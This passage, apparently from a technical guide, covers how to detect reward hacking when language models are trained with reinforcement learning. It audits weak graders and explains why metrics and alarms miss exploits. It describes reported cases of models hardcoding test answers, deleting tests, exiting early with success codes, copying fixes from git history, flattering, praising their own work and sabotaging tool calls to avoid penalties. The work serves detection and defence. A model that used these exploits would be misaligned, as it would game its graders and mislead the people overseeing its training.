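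In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. One patch, for example, set security options only for the exact file names in the tests. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the project's own fix and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on some input. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%.

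These attackers saw an excerpt of the official fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without the excerpt, the stronger attacker's figure fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes gives 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one when it had the excerpt. An audit result therefore depends on the attacker and the definition of a wrong patch, as well as on the tests.

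Rajan's first version reported that 14 tasks, or 28.6%, were hackable. In three of them, the only passing patches turned out to be the official fix, so the tests had correctly accepted them.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined patches that coding agents had submitted for all 500 tasks. They wrote stronger tests, partly by creating plausible wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed (19.8%), with at least one rejected on 251 tasks. In one task, the code had to convert a password to text, but the original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

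Stronger tests can introduce new errors. Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks where their new tests required details specific to the official fix, and they revised those tests before reporting the results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that 53 is the number of tasks with faulty new tests, not the number of valid patches those tests rejected.

Existing tests can also be too strict. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two families of language models audited 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks. To confirm that a task's tests were too strict, the auditors had to produce an alternative fix that the tests rejected. At least one model family confirmed this for 1,091 tasks, and both did for 963.

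Anyone who repairs a test suite should run each new test on a patch known to be correct and on the wrong patch it is meant to catch. When Rajan had a language model write repair tests, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the official fix. In another run, a model acting as judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A grader can still accept wrong solutions after extensive repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 387 of the 731 tasks in an earlier benchmark for engineers to revise, and a further audit that flagged 200. Rajan later tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 tasks from the revised benchmark and succeeded on 23.

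Attacks also miss some faults that simpler tests catch. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan took correct outputs and corrupted them in known ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, and none of Rajan's attacks had exposed these faults. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables with other values missing.

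Testing a grader before training shows where it is likely to accept errors, but not how much harm training on them will do. Before the training runs described earlier, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. On tasks where any did, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts during training failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Yet training on the weak tests did almost no harm to the models' performance on held-out problems.

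### Outputs nobody constructed

Selection error depends on which outputs are in the test. Without the padded answer, the recall-only grader in the five-output example would have a selection error of 0.08 instead of 0.20 and a signed gap of +0.04. The test would then barely show the grader's main fault.

The language-model grader in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment shows the same problem with real outputs. It scored the constructed explanations too low but the policy's own explanations at the start of training too high, giving them 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. In that case, the ranking test still correctly predicted little harm.

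Sampling from the untrained policy makes the test outputs more realistic, but it can miss rare outputs. Zhang found three tasks where the original tests accepted no incorrect programs among the initial samples, but more than half of the rewarded rollouts later failed the stronger tests. On each of these tasks, at most four of the 16 initial samples had passed the original tests. Finding no errors among four passing programs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 60%.

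Training can also make a rare kind of output common. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained with rubric-based rewards increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the required explanation was missing. In a set of 4,096 responses, keyword matching flagged 3,082 for such claims. Rescoring only those responses, with an instruction not to reward the claims alone, cut the average score of the whole set from 0.83 to 0.42. A test set with only correct, partial, padded, wrong and irrelevant answers could easily miss this fault, because it appears when a poor answer also claims to meet the criteria.

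Developers who test their graders before training still find faults during the run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training environments before launch, then made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. Some repaired broken tasks, and others closed loopholes, such as feedback that revealed the names of hidden tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an agent to search for hacks before training, repaired the environments and repeated the process. Because a changing policy may find shortcuts that the agent missed, it also reviewed rollouts throughout the run and made further repairs based on the findings.

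## Checking prompts, scoring and training metrics when reward climbs

When reward climbs during a run, the easiest thing to check is whether the prompts or the scoring changed. Suppose a policy scores 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.3 on hard ones throughout. If easy prompts make up 30% of the batch at first, average reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. If their share grows to 60%, the average rises to 0.60, even though the policy has neither improved nor learned to hack the reward.

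The mix can shift without anyone intending it. Since groups with identical rewards teach GRPO nothing, many recipes discard them and draw new prompts until the batch is full, a method called dynamic sampling. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, trained a multilingual model this way on several kinds of task. They express the effect on the mix as a proportion:

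share of kept groups ∝ share of prompts × fraction of groups with mixed rewards

A type of task gains weight when the policy starts to succeed at it sometimes and loses weight once the policy nearly always succeeds, even though the list of prompts stays the same. Raj and colleagues could not work out afterwards which mixture of tasks their model had trained on, because their surviving logs did not identify the discarded groups.

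Filtering prompts can push the reward curve up or hold it down. Suppose the policy fails every attempt at 40% of prompts and passes about half its attempts at each of the others. Average reward is about 0.30 over all prompts, and turning on a filter that drops the always-failed ones partway through a run raises it by about 0.20. Other filters hide real progress. *ReNCE* (2026) describes a rule that keeps a prompt only if at least half of its rollouts are wrong, so the pass rate in a training batch can't exceed 0.5 however good the policy gets. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports adding 500 problems every 100 steps, chosen from those the current model had failed in all 16 attempts. Reward should dip after each such addition.

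### Changes in the scoring

Length limits affect reward because a rollout that is cut off before it finishes usually fails. *DLER* (2025) gives zero reward to outputs over the limit. A policy can then gain reward by finishing sooner, and developers can raise reward by allowing longer outputs.

Answer format can account for most of an apparent gain. Raj and colleagues' released model improved by 34.8 points on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems where final answers are conventionally put in a marked box. The model boxed 55.2% of its answers before reinforcement learning and 91.6% afterwards. Accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The researchers attribute 33.13 points of the gain, or about 95%, to the increase in boxing. They did not regrade the unboxed answers, so it is unknown how many of those were correct.

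Updating the grader can change which of two models scores higher. In a later round, Raj and colleagues trained a damaged model to imitate an earlier, better one. The imitator scored 33.52 on exact match in a reading task, against 32.00 for the model it was copying, but a software update between the two evaluations had made exact match more lenient. On F1, which the update did not affect, the imitator scored lower, at 47.13 against 50.44.

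The baseline checkpoint needs checking too. The same team at first compared its trained model with the wrong checkpoint and got a 40-point gain on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. With the right checkpoint, the gain was 1.46 points. Nearly all the baseline scores had matched, and the researchers found the mistake only from the model's file path in their records. A run's log should include the checkpoint, the grader's version, the length limit and the prompts that the filter discarded, as well as the scores.

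### A fixed set of prompts

Developers can rule out most of these explanations by setting aside some prompts before training and testing every checkpoint on them with the same grader, length limit and sampling settings. The sampling settings include temperature, which controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens. Raj and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 in training, while *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes evaluations at 0.6, so curves recorded at those two temperatures would not be comparable.

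Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, held out 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 steps. Because each evaluation uses the same prompts, differences in difficulty cancel out when scores are compared. The remaining sampling noise in the average has a standard deviation of at most 0.004, compared with about 0.02 for a training batch of 512 rollouts. The held-out set also stayed the same throughout the run, while the training set changed because they stopped using any prompt once its pass rate reached 0.9.

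If the fixed-set score stays flat while training reward climbs, the likely cause is a change in the prompts or scoring, or overfitting to the training problems. If both climb, the policy is producing outputs that the grader scores higher. Those outputs may still be hacks, because a frozen grader keeps making the same errors.

Even a real gain on the fixed set can fail to carry over to other benchmarks. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on held-out problems kept improving after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

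When developers fix a grader during a run, they can keep the reward curve comparable before and after the fix by rescoring outputs from earlier checkpoints with the new version. To do this, they need to have saved the outputs as well as the scores.

### Splitting the rise

The change in average reward splits exactly into a part from the mix of prompts and a part from the scores:

change in average = sum of (change in share × old score) + sum of (new share × change in score)

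Each sum runs over the types of prompt. In the opening example, the first sum is 0.15 and the second is zero. If the policy had also improved from 0.80 to 0.85 on easy prompts, the average would have ended at 0.63. The change in mix would account for 0.15 of the rise and better scores for 0.03, and only the 0.03 would need to be explained by learning or hacking.

Grouping prompts by difficulty is useful, but the groups should be based on the starting policy's pass rates and then stay fixed. Otherwise prompts move from "hard" to "easy" as the policy improves. A policy that solves a prompt one time in ten also has a 19% chance of failing it 16 times in a row, and new attempts will then seem to show improvement even if the policy hasn't changed. Using one set of samples to form the groups and another to measure the starting scores avoids this.

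A reward increase concentrated on tasks with weak tests is more suspicious than one spread evenly across tasks. Auditing the grader before training can identify the tasks with weak tests, so the audit is also useful for grouping prompts.

Reward often has several components, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends plotting each one separately, along with measures of the task that are not part of the reward. For one group of tasks, Raj and colleagues used

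reward = task score + 0.3 × language score − 0.3 × repetition score

The language score is the fraction of words in the requested script. If it rises from 0.4 to 1.0, total reward rises by 0.18 even if the policy follows its instructions no better. Total reward can also stay level while one component rises and another falls.

### What each logged metric can show

Most training software also logs other metrics, which developers often check for signs of hacking. One metric in the table below, entropy, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

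| Metric | Under healthy learning | Under reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | With pass-or-fail rewards, follows the pass rate | The same |
| Two-peaked rewards | Solved and unsolved tasks can form two groups | Hacked and normal outputs can form two groups, until nearly all outputs are hacks |
| Output length | Can rise, fall or stay level | Rises if the grader favours long answers |
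| KL divergence | Rises as the policy changes | Rises, but a small trick may add little |
| Entropy | Often falls as the policy becomes surer | Falls if the policy settles on one trick, but can stay level |
| Task-specific count | Depends on whether good answers share the feature | Rises if the count matches the trick |

Reward variance adds no information beyond the average when the grader gives only 0 or 1, because the variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Variance could be more informative with graded rewards, but the evidence isn't encouraging. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports a test on an image generator trained against several reward models. Human experts judged that the generator began exploiting one of them at step 200. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards were not enough to detect this. KL divergence did spike, but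 it jumped similarly for all the rewards at once, so the spike could not identify which one was being exploited.

High reward variance can accompany good performance. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studied agents that act over several turns, found a correlation of 0.63 between reward variance and task reward.

A two-peaked reward distribution is informative only when rewards are graded, because pass-or-fail rewards always have peaks at 0 and 1. Even with graded rewards, someone has to read outputs from both peaks to find out whether the higher one contains hacks or good answers.

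Answer length is a reasonable metric to watch when a grader is known to favour long answers. Raj and colleagues saw this preference after they replaced their programmed graders with a model judge. On a task where the right answer is a short phrase from a passage, one model's median answer length was 210 characters at step 40, and its F1 score was 7.67. Ten steps later, the median was 83 characters and the score was 22.79. The reward's bonus for the shortest answer didn't prevent the long ones. The researchers do not think length alone explains the changes in score.

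But length can rise for good reasons. In the long training run in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), validation scores improved in some stages as outputs grew longer, and in another stage while length stayed about the same. Hacking can also occur without any increase in length, as when explanations filled up with unnecessary citations.

KL divergence has a similar weakness. Both learning and hacking move the policy away from its starting point, and researchers have seen KL and length change in similar ways in runs with and without hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that KL combines every change in token probabilities into one number, so a shortcut such as a flattering tone may barely change it. Suppose a policy raises the probability of opening with a flattering word from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else. That adds about 1.6 to the KL divergence of the whole response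 (in natural-log units), but only 0.0016 per token if the plot averages over 1,000 tokens.

Entropy is more useful for detecting a policy that has started to repeat itself. *RAGEN-2* identifies a failure in which entropy stays stable while the agent writes boilerplate reasoning that ignores the input. A measure of whether the reasoning could be matched to its own prompt correlated with final performance far more strongly than entropy did. Microsoft (2026) describes instability in agents that arises after tool calls and may not show up in overall entropy, reward or KL, so it is worth plotting these metrics separately for the steps that follow a tool call.

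### Counting the suspected trick

There is better evidence for counting particular features in the outputs, provided someone knows what to count. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic with a planted bug in the grader. Simple checks such as string matching worked as well for detecting the hacks as classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The model learned only obvious hacks, though, so the result may not extend to subtle ones.

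*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the onset of hacking in runs with planted biases. It defines onset as the first step at which two smoothed measures both pass a threshold: the gap between the biased reward and a clean version of it, and the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the shortcut. An ordinary run has no clean reward to compare with, but developers can still track the second measure.

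Comparing rewards for outputs to the same prompt with and without a feature shows whether the grader may be rewarding that feature. In Raj and colleagues' first run, answers in Latin script received 0.168 more reward on average than other answers to the same prompt. Meanwhile, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7% on a test of reading passages in Indian languages. The comparison doesn't prove that script caused the difference in reward, since the answers may also have differed in correctness or length.

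OpenAI used the same kind of comparison to explain why its models had begun mentioning goblins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for that personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI removed that reward signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from*.

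Counts like these can catch problems that variance and KL miss because they are based on knowledge of what a good answer should look like. Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors still applies to metrics computed only from rewards, probabilities and gradients.

### How an alarm rule behaves

The open-source monitor rlwatch, which provides the drift alarm described earlier, watches these metrics automatically and sends a message when one crosses a threshold. The default rule in *Reward mean drift* requires 50 consecutive steps in one direction and a total change of at least 0.1.

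Noise makes the rule miss most real climbs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, accuracy in the ordinary mathematics run rose from 7.1% at the first step to 41.3% at step 50, or about 0.7 points per step. With 1,024 rollouts per step, sampling noise alone would make accuracy fall on roughly one step in three. Each fall resets the count, so 50 rises in a row are extremely unlikely even in a climb that steep.

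Smoothing the curve makes long streaks possible, but slow exploits can still go undetected. To gain 0.1 over a 50-step streak, reward must rise by an average of 0.002 per step. A climb from 0.4 to 0.7 over 500 steps averages only 0.0006 per step, so it would need about 167 steps without a reversal to gain 0.1.

The warm-up can also make rlwatch miss hacking that starts early. Since rlwatch skips the first 50 steps, the drift alarm can't go off before about step 100. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems could earn reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. It learned to exploit this planted loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. A shorter warm-up would cause more false alarms during healthy early learning. A smoothed curve can also set off the alarm when the policy is simply getting better or when the share of easy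 prompts is growing.

The variance alarm also has a problem with pass-or-fail rewards. By default, rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* takes a baseline from the first 20 steps after the warm-up and warns when reward variance reaches three times that baseline. In the mathematics run, variance rose 3.7-fold during the first 50 steps through ordinary learning, which would have caused a false alarm without the warm-up. With the warm-up, the baseline would already be close to the highest variance that pass-or-fail rewards allow, so the alarm could never go off.

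rlwatch's *Detectors* warns that the tool's KL alarm misses slow drift by default, because it compares each value with a rolling average that drifts too. Users can freeze the baseline instead, but healthy learning also raises KL divergence over a long run, so a frozen baseline can cause false alarms.

rlwatch's default entropy alarm becomes critical after 50 steps with entropy below 1.0, and rlwatch's *Entropy collapse* suggests a lower threshold for models that normally run at low entropy. rlwatch's release announcement demonstrates the alarm on a simulated run and on a small GPT-2 model with a deliberately wrong learning rate, but gives no false alarm or miss rates for reward hacking.

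Lowering the learning rate is the usual remedy for unstable training, but rlwatch's *Playbook* warns that it won't fix reward hacking, because a policy that learns more slowly still reaches the exploit eventually. For the drift alarm, it advises users to "Investigate, don't stop."

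## Choosing and reading sampled outputs

People can count how often a trick appears only after they suspect it, and the most direct way to find one is to read what the policy wrote. Reading also provides evidence of correctness, which Moya and colleagues proved the training record lacks. *MiMo-V2.6* describes batches of about 25,000 rollouts per step, so people can read only a tiny fraction of a run, and their choice of which rollouts to read matters a lot.

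### A reading procedure

The procedure below serves two purposes: finding hacks and estimating how common they are.

1. Choose 20 prompts from the fixed evaluation set. For each prompt, take one output from an early checkpoint and one from the latest.
2. Draw accepted outputs at random from the latest checkpoint, across all the prompts.
3. Add the 20 highest-scoring outputs, and 20 outputs from the prompts whose scores have risen most.
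4. Shuffle everything, and hide the training step and the score.
5. For each output, write down what the task requires, then a verdict and the evidence for it.
6. Reveal the steps and scores, and compare the early outputs with the late ones.

The pairs in step 1 can reveal a habit that looks harmless in a single output. For example, if 18 of the 20 late health answers end by inviting more questions and only two of the early ones do, the policy has probably learned that this ending raises the reward.

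The outputs in step 3 come from where hacks are most likely. (With a pass-or-fail grader, every accepted output has the same score, so only the prompts with the largest gains are useful.) This selection makes the outputs unsuitable for estimating how common hacking is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accepted outputs are hacks, and all 100 are among the 200 highest scores. Someone who reads 50 of those 200 will find about 25 hacks. That is a very good way to discover the trick, but it gives a hacking rate of about 50% when the true rate is 1%.

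In the random sample, every accepted output has the same chance of selection, so the share of hacks in the sample is a fair estimate of the share at that checkpoint. This estimate must exclude the targeted outputs.

### How many random outputs to read

If q is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, the chance that n random outputs include at least one is

chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of hacks | Chance of at least one in 50 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
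|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 92.3% | 59 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |

If a sample of n outputs contains no hacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of hacks among all outputs is about 3/n. That is about 6% for 50 outputs and 1% for 300. Reading 300 outputs at three minutes each takes 15 hours, and long agent rollouts take much longer.

A small sample that contains hacks gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. If 6 of 50 outputs are hacks, the estimated share is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 24%. That is enough to show a problem, but not enough to determine how much of the rise in reward it explains.

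The formula assumes independent outputs, but rollouts for the same prompt often exploit the same loophole because it is specific to that task. Suppose 1% of prompts have a loophole and the policy exploits it every time. Reading all 16 rollouts for each of 19 prompts (304 outputs) gives only a 17% chance of finding a loophole, while reading one rollout from each of 304 prompts gives a 95% chance.

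These figures are also correct only if the reader recognises every hack. If the true share is 1%, a reader who misses half of the hacks has a 78% chance of catching at least one in 299 outputs. If that reader finds none in 300 outputs, the upper limit on the share is about 2%.

### Recording a verdict

Hiding the training step and score keeps readers from finding hacks just because they expect them late in training or among high scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* includes a test of how well people agree when they read this way. The paper introduces CHERRL, an environment for training a model against a judge with a known, planted bias. Five of the researchers independently read 120 outputs from four CHERRL training runs, with equal numbers from before, around and after the onset of hacking. They saw the prompt, the output and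 a description of the shortcut, and rated the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant.

On average, pairs of readers gave the same rating 85% of the time, and all five readers agreed on 85 of the 120 outputs. There was only one case in which one reader called the shortcut absent and another called it dominant. These readers knew which shortcut to look for, so the result shows that people can agree on whether a known shortcut is present, but noticing an unknown one is harder.

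It helps a human reader to decide what a correct answer requires before judging the answer. For *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers had a coding agent attempt each task four times and gave all four attempts to an auditing agent. The auditor first stated what a correct solution requires and checked whether the tests captured it, then judged each patch and compared its verdict with the reward.

Reviewers should classify each accepted output as correct, an honest mistake, an exploit of a loophole, a grader malfunction, or unclear. They should also record evidence specific enough for someone else to check. For the sum_squares program with memorised answers, a useful entry would be: "This is an exploit. The program returns the two answers in the visible tests and 0 for everything else. It returns 0 for [2, 1, 1, 2], where the specification requires 10."

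A few rejected outputs are also worth reading, because the MiMo auditor flagged failed patches that it judged correct. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check for nearly identical patches that received different grades. Beam's developers also used model judges to examine tasks where every attempt had failed and find out whether each task was hard, badly specified or broken.

### What to look for

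The examples in this table are simple, but each exploit has a legitimate counterpart that a reader could easily mistake for it.

| Exploit | What a reader might see | Legitimate output that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Style padding | A health answer with three general tips that have nothing to do with the question | A longer answer that adds a warning the patient needs |
| Flattery | A reply that calls a business plan brilliant and ignores its main flaw | Praise for a plan that is sound |
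| Self-praise | An essay that misses the word limit, followed by a note that it meets every requirement | An accurate checklist of the requirements |
| Hardcoded answers | A program that returns 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 otherwise | A program that treats an empty list separately because the specification says to |
| Altered tests | A patch that deletes the failing test | A patch that updates a test because the request changes the expected result |
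| Leaked answers | An agent that installs a newer release of the package it is repairing and copies the fix | An agent that reads older versions of the code to find out when the bug appeared |
| Interference with the environment | A program that exits with a success code before the tests run | An agent that installs a missing dependency so that the tests can run |

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) includes altered tests, special handling of test inputs and early exits with a success code in its list of known exploits. To tell these from legitimate work, the reader has to check the output against the task. For example, a special case for an empty list follows from the specification, but a special case for [1, 4, 9] is there only because a test uses that list.

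A reader who suspects a leak needs to trace where the information came from. The MiMo developers kept each project's history up to the version the agent had to repair and removed everything later. This is a sensible dividing line because someone fixing a bug would normally have the earlier history, but a later commit may contain the answer.

Some rollouts are ambiguous at first. An agent repairing the documentation tool Sphinx wrote, "Let me look for the fix. The issue is likely fixed in later versions." It then listed the available versions. It had not copied anything yet, but the MiMo developers describe this step as a precursor to copying the solution. A reader who stopped there could not tell whether the agent went on to use a leaked answer or write its own.

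### What developers found in their rollouts

Developers of coding agents have repeatedly found rollouts containing leaked answers, often taken from the version-control history. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes training environments that contained each project's full history, including the later commit with the fix. In a run with a 9-billion-parameter model, about 5% of rollouts at step 10 used a command that accessed this later history. By step 200, 99% did. The researchers estimated that this behaviour added 0.30 to mean reward.

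Reading rollouts early would probably have caught it, because fifty random rollouts from step 10 would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one such command.

Once someone has found a trick like this, a text search can track it. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracked the same behaviour in a 32-billion-parameter model by searching its rollouts for commands such as "git log --all". The search counts attempts, so someone still has to read a sample of the rollouts to see how often the agent found the fix and used it.

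When one route to the answer is closed, agents can still find others. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents also downloaded the project's current source code from GitHub. According to *Maco-RL*, one agent copied a working implementation from a folder of build files, and another recovered the code from a parallel source directory and then repaired the import errors.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) gives rates for several of these behaviours before its developers added defences. Agents read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the official fix in 1.9%. In another 2.5%, the grader applied the official fix itself, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work. A reader who saw only a bad patch with full reward might have blamed the policy for the grader's error.

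The MiMo developers reviewed their final run, and the share of rollouts confirmed as hacks stayed below 2%. They gave those rollouts zero reward, so training did not reinforce them. The figure covers only hacks the developers recognised, and even 1% of a batch is about 250 rollouts.

In separate audits, they read patches as a maintainer would and also found bad habits that are harder to classify. Policies trained without an extra grader for patch quality increasingly wrote code that hid errors, loosened input checks or changed settings specifically for the evaluation. These policies also added code for compatibility problems that might never occur. Some of these patches may well fix the reported bug, but they raise the chance of passing in ways the request didn't call for.

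Reading outputs one at a time can miss an exploit that consists of doing something reasonable too often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe training the coding model Composer on the reactions of users of the code editor Cursor. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. A clarifying question is the right response to an ambiguous request, so many of these conversations would look fine on their own. But the percentage of responses that contained edits fell sharply. The developers caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

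Composer also learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so a broken call avoided a negative reward. Anyone reading only the remaining training examples would have missed this exploit. The sample has to come from everything the policy produced, including discarded outputs.

### Known biases planted in a judge

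Developers' accounts rarely establish when hacking began or how the policy would have done without it. The CHERRL experiments can, because the researchers planted the judge's faults themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and calculated the reward as

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

One judge gave the clean score by comparing the answer with written criteria. A second judge set the bonus to 1 if the answer had a particular feature and 0 if it didn't. The four planted biases favoured certain words, phrases of blessing or good wishes, self-praise, and a rigid format. The researchers tried each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (answering health questions), for a total of eight runs.

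Hacking appeared in six of them. The researchers dated its onset by trying 12 combinations of thresholds and taking the most common result. The ranges below cover the results from all 12 combinations.

| Dataset | Favoured feature | Onset, in steps | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
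| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise in a good answer were about half the odds in a poor one. On both datasets, the lower the ratio, the later the hacking began.

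According to the researchers, training reinforces everything in a successful answer. If good answers already tend to contain the feature, it becomes more common as the policy learns to write them, and the policy receives the bonus more often. If the feature appears mostly in poor answers, training reinforces it less, or the pressure to answer well works against it. The two runs without hacking involved blessings in VerInstruct and the rigid format in HealthBench. The researchers suspect that both features were too rare in those runs for the policy to discover them before training ended.

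This pattern rests on six runs with one small model, and the ratios are not very stable. The ratio for format was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The size of the bonus also matters. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 in the run that favoured certain words on HealthBench moved onset from step 133 to step 70. Still, the result is a problem for anyone reading outputs, because it suggests that the earliest hacks will be features that good answers often have anyway.

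The format hack also spread unusually slowly. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the favoured words every time but the format in only 66% of attempts. The share of high-scoring answers with that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, so neighbouring checkpoints would have looked much the same.

Hacking did not lower every benchmark score. The VerInstruct model that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained on the clean score alone and 31.7 before training. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the hacked model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained one and 10.3 before training. The researchers suspect that the evaluator also gave higher scores to the style the hacked model had picked up. The hacked model's gain over its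 starting score is small, but anyone who checked only Arena-Hard would have preferred it to the cleanly trained model.

Two of the HealthBench models improved while they hacked the reward. The starting model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench test, the model that learned the favoured words scored 44.4, and the one that learned the favoured tone scored 43.2. Clean training raised the score to 47.4, so the models trained with planted biases lost much of the possible gain, but not all of it.

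### Searching the log from coarse to fine

The CHERRL researchers also built a language-model agent that reads the training log to find when hacking began. The agent had access to each rollout's step, prompt, output, total score and scoring criteria, but not the clean score or the bonus. A person with the same log could follow its method.

The agent first compares early and late checkpoints and looks for a feature that has become common. It measures that feature at widely spaced steps, finds the interval where the frequency rises, and examines that interval more closely. Before reporting a hack, it reads high-scoring outputs to check its explanation. If no explanation holds up, it reports nothing. In one HealthBench run, the agent noticed answers ending with "feel free", traced the phrase back through the log, and put the onset at step 91, which matched the researchers' reference.

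Skipping the middle of the log leads to wrong estimates of when hacking began. An exploratory version with a different model checked mainly the first and last checkpoints of a VerInstruct run. It detected the hacking but dated its onset to step 631, when the trick was obvious, instead of the reference onset at step 116. The researchers recommend that a human-written report on onset include an early baseline without the trick, the period when it spreads, and later outputs showing that it still earns reward.

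The better of the two main versions found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. The researchers compared it with monitors (automated detectors) that judged three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, considering each step separately. These monitors missed the hacking in three of the six runs, all on HealthBench. Showing them the scores didn't help. A friendly closing line in a medical answer is hard to recognise as a hack without earlier answers for comparison.

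The comparison favours the agent, which used about 16 times as many tokens as the monitors. The test also left out the two runs without hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The agent sometimes got the date nearly right for the wrong reason. In the HealthBench run with planted self-praise, one version was off by a single step but described the trick as a formatting template. A person would need to read the outputs before changing the grader based on such a report.

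### Grouping outputs before reading

Readers can also let software sort the outputs and then read a few from each group. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Grift that sorts outputs by their gradients. For each output, Grift calculates which small parameter changes would make the model more likely to write it. The idea is that copying an answer and working it out call for different changes, even when the written reasoning looks similar. Grift uses only the five layers that most change the text's internal representation, and compresses the result to 1,024 numbers.

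A standard clustering algorithm then divides the outputs into two groups. An expert reads the 16 outputs nearest the centre of each group and decides which group contains more hacks. Grift scores each remaining output by its distance from the two centres, so scoring the whole set requires reading only 32 outputs.

Wang and colleagues tested Grift on small models. For the mathematics and programming tasks, they planted the correct answer in the prompt, disguising it as a problem number in mathematics. They planted nothing in a set of multiple-choice logic questions, because the model could get rewards by guessing. Grift separated hacks from honest answers better than a language model that read the reasoning. The researchers also used Grift to choose outputs for further training on the mathematics task. Accuracy without a usable hint rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose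 correct answers at random.

The clustering always makes two groups, even if the policy isn't hacking at all, so the reader has to be willing to conclude that both are clean. It also tends to make groups of similar size, and it got worse on the mathematics task once hacks exceeded 90% of the outputs. Because the 32 outputs come from the centres of the groups, they can't replace a random sample for estimating how common hacking is.

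The experiment also shows how much careful reading can miss. A language model played the expert, without knowing what the loophole was. On the programming task, it correctly picked the cleaner group and judged 94% to 100% of the outputs it read from that group to be honest. But when the researchers tested the group by replacing the correct hints with wrong ones, they found that only 55% to 59% of it was honest.

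The written reasoning in such outputs may contain no sign of the shortcut. In one mathematics example, the model reasoned plausibly to the hinted answer, 6, without mentioning the hint. When the researchers removed the hint, the model answered 5.

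## Scoring the outputs again with independent graders and new tasks

People can read only a few outputs, but an independent grader can score every saved output. Developers can also test the policy on new prompts to see whether a gain carries over to problems it hasn't practised.

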